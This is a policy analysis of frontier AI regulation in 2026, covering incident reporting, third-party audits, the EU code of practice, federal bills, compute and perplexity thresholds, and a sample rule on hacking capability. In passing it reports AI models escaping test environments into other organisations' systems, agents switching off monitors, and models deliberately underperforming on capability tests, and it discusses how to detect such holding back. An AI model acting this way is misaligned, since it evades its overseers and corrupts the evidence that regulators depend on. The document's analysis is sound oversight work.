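A developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft of the weights of the world's strongest model, as long as nobody was hurt. Many of the known incidents from 2026 probably fall outside the definition too. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Unless someone was injured, Anthropic would have to report these cases only if the models had deceived it in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and it may prefer to conclude that it doesn't have to report.

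A better definition would include near-misses, such as any theft of model weights, entry into an outsider's system or case of an agent switching off its monitor. These events are common enough to learn from, and an auditor could check a company's reports against its logs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 after its first year, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

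Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought most of it into line with California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers but, like SB 53, requires no independent audit.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company may know little about the cause after three days, so Illinois lets it file an amended report later. This is sensible because officials may need to warn other companies before the investigation ends.

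Without audits, the state depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who could expose a false statement, but an employee has to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

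### The Illinois audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

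These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Gujarat's system worked the same way before the experiment, when false reports were common. The Illinois act does not provide for back-checks or address shared donors or employees who move between developers and auditors.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The act doesn't mention queries to the model or private conversations with staff, so auditors should settle both in the contract.

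The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks, model reports and public statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report one, unless the failure also broke the company's own framework. The developer also writes that framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, so a company that promises less will find it easier to comply.

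The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, any significant failures to comply and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it with a summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. If they ask for more, the developer may still make the same redactions, so the officials who enforce the law may never see the evidence behind a finding.

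A yearly audit could also finish late. The act specifies when the developer must hire an auditor and when it must publish the report, but sets no deadline for completing the audit. The state could require the auditor to report within, say, six months of being hired.

Only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about the minimum cost of an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. The $3 million maximum for later violations is 0.006 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The fines are therefore too small to deter a leading developer by themselves, so the law will depend on companies' reluctance to break it openly.

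Even so, the act could influence audits across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together form a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The audit requirement in that standard depends on Illinois's law alone, which the Trump administration strongly opposed. Illinois would also let a developer comply through a federal law instead, if that law required equivalent audits and incident reports.

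### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

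The act doesn't oblige developers to use outside evaluators. The code of practice does, but a company can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the act. Under the code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search.

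The second exception allows for the shortage of auditors, but a developer could exploit it by offering a week's access and a contract that forbids publication, then reporting that nobody suitable applied. To prevent this, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, could ask to see the terms the developer offered and publish a list of available evaluators.

The code covers more incidents than the American laws. A developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if no one was hurt. It should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten.

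The Commission also has stronger powers than any of the three states. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, a much stronger reason to cooperate than a fine of $1 million. The power to appoint experts could matter most for independence, because the developer would not choose who evaluates its model.

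### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on private verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
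- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses private verifiers, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they would test models before employees or the public could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

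Government evaluators would not depend on a company for fees or future contracts, and the SAFE AI Act would give them a legal right of entry. But the government would need many more evaluators than it could quickly hire. Permanent teams at the six companies in the accord would take about 144 people, and the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them. Private verifiers could use staff from several countries and professions, but Congress would have to decide who chooses and pays them. If the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts could have the same main weakness as the Illinois law.

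Requiring approval before release would give the MONITOR Act's reviews real consequences. It could also create a queue, because OpenAI alone releases notable models faster than one team could review them thoroughly. Under pressure to clear the queue, the regulator might approve models after a superficial check.

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

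The FRONTIER Act has already changed a great deal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the July version with support from members of both parties. It would have varied developers' duties by size and set uniform national rules for audits and incident reports to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further.

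AI companies disagree about how strict a federal law should be. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

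### Private verifiers approved by a state

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, is meant to create a supply of auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply, what qualifications they need and how it will suspend those that break the rules.

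The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, allows verifiers to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether a verifier is free from the company's control, and it can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any company.

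Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The first would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to develop safety standards and certify models, for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. A version described in a California Assembly analysis would have created a commission to write audit standards, including a minimum standard. Under the law as passed, working groups are to help identify standards, but developers don't have to meet any.

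This omission is serious because an approved auditor still needs a standard to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. She still sees the law as a first step towards more compulsory audits. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with rules on independence and transparency.

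Developers have one legal reason to use a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard. The audit rightly does not settle the case, since a company could otherwise escape liability by getting a weak one.

Albergotti (2026) objects that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately (*US needs nimble approach to technological governance*). This objection is weaker against SB 813 than against a law that prescribes particular tests, because SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The slow timetable is a bigger problem. The criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has approved any verifiers.

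### Whether to require audits before there are enough auditors

Requiring audits too early can produce meaningless certificates. If a dozen developers need an audit by the same date and only a few teams can do one properly, the developers those teams can't take on will hire whoever is available. A firm with no experience of frontier models can still compare a policy with a checklist and sign a report. A developer that only wants to satisfy the law could shop for a cheap audit, as some plants in Gujarat did.

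An empty certificate can do more harm than no audit. Customers may trust a dangerous product because someone has approved it, and its developer can cite the certificate in court. Honest auditors also lose business to cheaper ones, so the market may not improve over time.

Delaying audit requirements also does harm, because few people will train as auditors if nobody has to pay for audits. An accounting firm that spends two years building a team of twenty needs to know it will have clients. Philanthropy has paid for METR and a few similar groups, but it has not produced an industry. Meanwhile, a developer with something to hide can refuse every audit request, and regulators learn little about its work. Singer and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench bad rules but acting late can leave people exposed to serious harm.

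The history in Gujarat supports mandating audits early, with good incentives for auditors, rather than waiting a long time. Compulsory audits there did not become reliable with time alone, but they improved quickly under the new incentives. The comparison is limited because Gujarat had enough people who could measure air pollution, while AI auditing lacks both people and settled methods, and a good payment system does not enable auditors to detect problems that nobody knows how to test for.

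Lawmakers therefore shouldn't require more certainty than auditors can provide. Even while the field is young, auditors can usefully report that they checked two specific claims in a particular way and found no failure, but certifying that a model is safe would be misleading.

### Phasing in the duties

Illinois already delays its audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But the delay helps only if training starts early enough. A two-year training programme that opened in autumn 2027 would produce its first graduates in autumn 2029, almost two years after the requirement begins.

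A law could instead increase auditing in steps. The next table gives one possible schedule for the six companies in the accord, using the team sizes and cost per person from the earlier estimates of how many auditors the field needs.

| From | Audits of each company | Full-time auditors for all six | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One two-month review of one or two important claims | 6 | $3 million |
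| 2028 | Four two-month reviews, one for each category of risk | 24 | $11 million |
| 2030 | Four permanent teams | 144 | $67 million |

Existing groups could carry out the first step now and probably the second, with some strain. The third step needs 120 more auditors than the second. A programme with 30 places a year, starting in autumn 2027, would train 60 of them by the end of 2030, so at least 60 more would have to come from other professions. If recruitment fell short, the permanent teams could start with the two most urgent categories of risk.

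Several duties need no auditors and could apply immediately. Developers could keep the logs that a later audit will need, report near-misses, protect employees who talk to assessors and publish the terms they offer to outside evaluators. Companies covered by the Illinois act can also run a trial audit before the law requires one, as Levi and colleagues suggest, which would show the company and the auditor what records are missing.

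Any phased plan faces the objection that AI develops faster than the phases. Hashim and colleagues raise it against the SAFE AI Act, most of which would not take effect for 18 months. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI would release about 28 notable models in that time. The draft partly answers the objection by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. A phased audit law should include similar powers so that officials can act on a serious finding from the first small review.

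Companies may also lobby to postpone each step by pointing to the shortage of auditors. The law should set the dates in advance and let the regulator postpone a step only once, for at most a year, after publishing a count of the qualified auditors available. If a developer cannot find an auditor by the deadline, the regulator should appoint one at the developer's expense. Developers would then have no incentive to avoid an audit by offering terms that no good auditor would accept.

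## Setting requirements that follow what current systems can do

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither threshold measures what a model can do, so many people want requirements based on the abilities of current systems instead.

One claim, about timing, is that a duty should begin when a system reaches a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Another, about feasibility, is that a rule should not demand proof or safeguards that current methods cannot provide. A lawmaker can accept either claim without the other, and the two sometimes conflict.

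### The case for each claim

The best argument for tying requirements to what current systems can do is that people who disagree about the future can still agree to them. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made this case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is preventing users from easily getting that help. Someone who thinks this ability is twenty years away loses little by agreeing, because the commitment requires almost nothing of the developer until then.

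The large developers already use this approach. Their safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples. But a company can rewrite a voluntary framework when its models approach a threshold and the safeguards become expensive.

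Requirements should be feasible because a rule that demands impossible proof forces the regulator to block every agent or accept weaker evidence and call it proof. For example, suppose a law required proof that an agent deletes a user's files in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks. That would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure, which would cost $300 million at $10 a trial, for every new model. Blocking every agent might be the right policy, but a legislature should choose it openly. Accepting weaker evidence would produce empty certificates that make audits worthless.

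### When a dangerous ability arrives before the test

The two claims conflict when a model gains a dangerous ability that nobody can yet measure. The duty has begun under the timing claim, but no one can show that it has, and the feasibility claim prevents the regulator from demanding proof that the model is safe. A developer could therefore release the model without breaking any rule.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed shared limits on how far companies develop their models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that with the next gains in ability, today's main methods of alignment auditing will decline further and models will recognise tests more often. If he is right, auditors will be able to prove less about the models that matter most.

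Treating evidence and restraint separately solves this problem. A developer may be unable to prove that a model is safe, but it can always keep the model from the public, limit it to approved users or record what it does. The feasibility claim therefore limits what a rule can require a developer to prove, but it does not justify releasing the model without proof. Karnofsky's commitments work this way, since they include a promise to delay.

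Restricting untested models could keep a useful model out of use for months because the science of testing is slow. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. A rule that restricts untested models therefore needs to specify who can lift the restriction and when.

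### How much evidence to require before acting

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should both use evidence and help produce it. It recommends that regulators consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Governments could get better evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, tracking harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

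In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof is partly waiting for the companies to provide it. The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, such as registering models and protecting whistleblowers.

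Both papers recommend that governments start by requiring information, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues concentrate on making the evidence credible and useful, while Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell concentrate on the harm that can occur before the evidence exists.

California's experience is one test of the argument. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. A year later he signed SB 53, which was narrower and less strict. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, calls this a mistake. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in,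 because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in. The case supports Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's argument for incident reports, which cost little and would have been useful before anyone could prove they were needed. It provides less evidence about SB 1047's more expensive duties.

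### What present methods can supply

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists technical problems that limit what regulators and auditors can do. It groups them by task, such as assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying a claim about it and keeping it secure. Researchers have made progress on some of these problems since then, but the hardest remain open. The table applies the evidence from earlier sections to five requirements a lawmaker might set.

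| Demand | Possible in December 2026? | What a rule can ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Yes, for tasks that testers can repeat cheaply | The number of independent trials and the judge's error rate |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly, because the result depends on the testers' skill | Tests with the safeguards off and after further training |
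| Show that a model has no hidden goals | No | Checks of training, internals and internal use, with their limits |
| Show that no unmonitored copy is running | Not if the company is cheating | Matched server and monitoring logs, and an account of the chips |
| Let outsiders study the weights with no risk of a leak | Only on small systems | Auditors' programs running on the developer's servers |

A law could require the best available method and have a technical agency publish a list of methods that qualify. If the law itself named the methods in the last column, it would soon be out of date.

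### Compute, capability and company size as triggers

A trigger is the measured condition that makes a requirement apply. Compute is the usual choice because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, large-scale training is easy to detect and quantify. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). But they can estimate compute before training begins, so a government can ask for notice, a risk assessment and better security in advance.

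In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. But they warn against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which safeguards to require.

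At the speed assumed earlier, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours. The UK's Isambard-AI could supply that much in 53 days if nobody else used it, so even a public research machine could train a model that falls under the EU's rules. All of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could together have reached SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two and a half days.

Yet in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, and that many used considerably less. This figure includes training after the initial stage (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold, according to a reply to the post. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier appear to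 fall below it.

Developers can also stay under a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more compute when the model runs. None of the threshold rules it compares counts the compute used to run a model, so a developer could have a model try a hard problem a thousand times and keep the best answer without adding to the model's training total.

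Better algorithms also make thresholds harder to set, because they reduce the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability. If that compute fell threefold a year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Belfield, however, expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few leading systems. A regulator that wants to track the leading companies should raise the threshold, while one worried about a specific danger should lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

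*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Training spread across many small clusters would undermine the first condition, and better algorithms would undermine the second.

A capability test measures the danger more directly. To test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, for example, evaluators can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 30 of 100 succeed with it and 12 of 100 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. Such tests are slow and expensive, and a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

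Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can no longer distinguish models once most of them score close to the maximum. On MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent without cheating.

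Company size is the simplest trigger. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest using a company's spending on AI research instead. Unlike a revenue threshold, a spending threshold would cover a start-up with billions in investment but no customers. Triggers based on company size suit duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting model weights and monitoring internal use.

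| Trigger | When it is known | Main gap | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models and heavy use of compute after training | Reuse a model or split the work |
| Capability test | During or after training | Abilities that nobody thought to test | Hold back the model's performance |
| Revenue or spending | Every year | Small companies with strong models | Move work to a partner or subsidiary |
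| Perplexity | During or after the first stage of training | Abilities gained in later training | Make the score worse without weakening the model |

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November 2026, would base the shared limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a measurement of training instead of a dangerous ability. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits with safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

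Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Suppose a model predicts four words and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50, 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the model's loss, and perplexity is e<sup>1.04</sup>, or 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

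OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.14. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is about 2. He does not know what they will be. This favors a general measure, because a regulator can't write a test for an ability nobody has predicted.

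Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The next table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on an index that Anthropic uses internally, as reported in two Chinese articles, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

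| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | About 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | About 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | About 2.47 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A regulator watching only perplexity would have seen little change over those years, while models learned to reason through long problems.

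Kaplan's other main objection is that a developer can raise the measured loss without weakening the model. For example, it could train a model to reserve 5 per cent of every prediction for a meaningless symbol. Each correct word then gets 95 per cent of its former probability, which adds 0.05 to the loss. A model at 0.70 would appear to be at 0.75, and the developer could restore its full performance by blocking the symbol before using it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest a cruder trick, which is to train a model never to write the letter Z, so that it has infinite perplexity on any text containing one. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

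Comparing companies is difficult too, because their models divide text differently into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a loss of 0.99 per token. A second model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 130 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.76. That difference is as large as the whole improvement since GPT-3.5, but it comes only from how the models divide the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, provided the companies also used the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of texts.

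Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves for one class of models. A thousand-token calculation might depend on one minus sign. If the model gives that sign a probability of 1 per cent and every other token 99.9 per cent, its perplexity is 1.006, but it will almost certainly get the sign wrong.

Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have already contributed to incidents. Larsen and colleagues worry about an overhang, in which companies keep finding better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ends. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would create a standard that others could improve.

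In addition to perplexity, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these are a better basis for a rule than perplexity alone. Perplexity is still useful as an early warning and for checking whether a model's test scores are suspiciously low for its pretraining.

### What a yearly review would have missed

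The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. People could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize.

Suppose a rule had imposed duties on any model that scored 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and a regulator checked every March. The regulator would have recorded almost no ability in March 2026, then found out in March 2027 that a model had passed the threshold at least four months earlier. OpenAI alone would have released about six more notable models in those four months at its 2025 rate. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but a test of hacking or biology could become outdated just as quickly.

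The two November scores also show how much the setup matters, since a threshold of 80 per cent would have covered Astra under one setup but not the other. A rule therefore has to specify which result counts. The higher score is the better guide to danger, because users and attackers can also adapt a setup.

Perplexity began to fall faster just as suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A regulator who set a limit in January 2026 using the old trend would have expected loss to fall by 0.02 over the following year. At the new rate, loss falls that far in less than two months, and it falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The exact rate is uncertain because the trend since February is based on few models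 and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time of year, a yearly review detects it six months late on average, and a quarterly review about six weeks late. Testing each new model before wide use removes most of the delay. Regular reviews are still necessary to check whether the tests and thresholds make sense.

### A sample rule

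The following rule covers models that can break into defended computer networks without human help. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or spends more than $500 million a year on AI development. The regulator can add any other model that matches a covered one on public tests.
2. **Test.** Before wide internal use or release, an independent evaluator gives the model 200 private tasks on isolated copies of company networks. Each would take a human expert at least a day.
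3. **Trigger.** The duties begin if the model's true success rate could plausibly be 20 per cent or more, judged by the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.
4. **Duties.** The developer limits the model's hacking abilities to approved users, strengthens the protection of its weights, monitors its use and has outsiders attack the safeguards.
5. **Updates.** A technical agency reviews the tasks and the threshold every three months, and within 14 days of a serious incident.
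6. **Default.** If nobody can complete a valid test, the developer treats the model as if it had passed the threshold, for up to 90 days. An outside panel then decides what to allow.

Compute and spending determine only which models the evaluator tests. High compute or high spending is enough to require a test, so a large company can't avoid the rule by training an efficient model. The duties depend on the test results, as Heim and Koessler advise.

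Using the upper end of the confidence interval makes the rule more cautious when the result is less certain. With 200 tasks, the upper end reaches 20 per cent when the model solves 29 of them (14.5 per cent). With 1,000 tasks, it reaches 20 per cent when the model solves 176 (17.6 per cent). A developer who thinks the smaller test is unfair can pay for a larger one, so the rule gives developers a reason to improve the evidence.

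If each task uses 25 million tokens, one run through the 200 tasks costs about $24,000 at the GPT-6 Astra price worked out earlier, and five runs cost about $120,000. The evaluator should use both a standard setup and the developer's best one, and count the higher score. An overseer could choose the evaluator at random from several qualified groups, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The developer can carry out all four duties with current methods. The rule doesn't require the developer to prove that nobody can ever misuse the model, so it is consistent with the feasibility claim. The timing claim determines when the duties begin, and the default applies where the two claims conflict.

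The legislature should define the danger, the duties and the default in law, and leave the tasks and the threshold to the agency. Otherwise it would have to pass a new law for every new test. The agency could replace a quarter of the tasks at each review, and retire any that most models solve. It should be able to lower the threshold immediately but have to consult the public before raising it, since a mistake that leaves a dangerous model unrestricted is harder to reverse than one that restricts a safe model.

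Developers would most resist the rule for what happens when the 90-day limit runs out. Automatic approval would let a developer wait out the limit, while automatic refusal would let a slow regulator block a harmless model forever. The panel should therefore have to decide at the deadline, using whatever evidence exists, and publish its reasons. It could allow a release to a few thousand users with close monitoring, which would produce more evidence for the next decision. A developer that caused the delay by refusing access should not get a decision until it cooperates.

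### Catching a model that holds back

A developer could train a model to do badly on hacking tests, or a model might do so on its own. Evaluators can't rely on talking to the model to detect this, and access to its internals helped little in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

The sample rule would therefore need the evaluator to test a version of the model without safety training, train the model briefly on similar tasks, and compare the model's score with its general ability, its perplexity and records of what it has done inside the company. The law would also protect employees who report a rigged test, and impose a penalty based on the company's turnover.

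Suppose a new model solves 22 of the 200 tasks. The upper end of the interval is 16 per cent, so the duties don't apply yet. But other models with similar general ability solve about 50, and the company's records show the new model breaking into a practice network in an hour. The evaluator trains it on 40 separate example tasks and tests it again. It now solves 58, or 29 per cent, and the duties begin. The higher score is the right one to use even if the extra training taught the model something new, because an attacker who stole the weights could train it the same way.

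If the evaluator can't explain the gap, the test isn't valid and the default applies. A developer then gains nothing from a confusing result and has a reason to hand over the records that would explain it.

### Which steps need public compute and auditors

| Step | Public compute | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting compute and spending | None | Occasional checks of the records |
| Writing and trying out the tasks | Yes, using open-weight models | Specialists in hacking and in AI tests |
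| Testing a closed model | For judging results, but the model runs on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Further training to find hidden abilities | For open-weight models | Yes |
| Attacking the safeguards | A little, for developing methods | Yes |
| Quarterly updates | Yes, to run new tasks on several models | A small permanent team |
| Applying the default | None | None |

Public compute matters most before any audit begins, when the agency is developing its tasks. The agency can develop them with open-weight models on a shared facility and keep the final set private. If it had to build them on a developer's machines, that developer could learn what the tasks contain.

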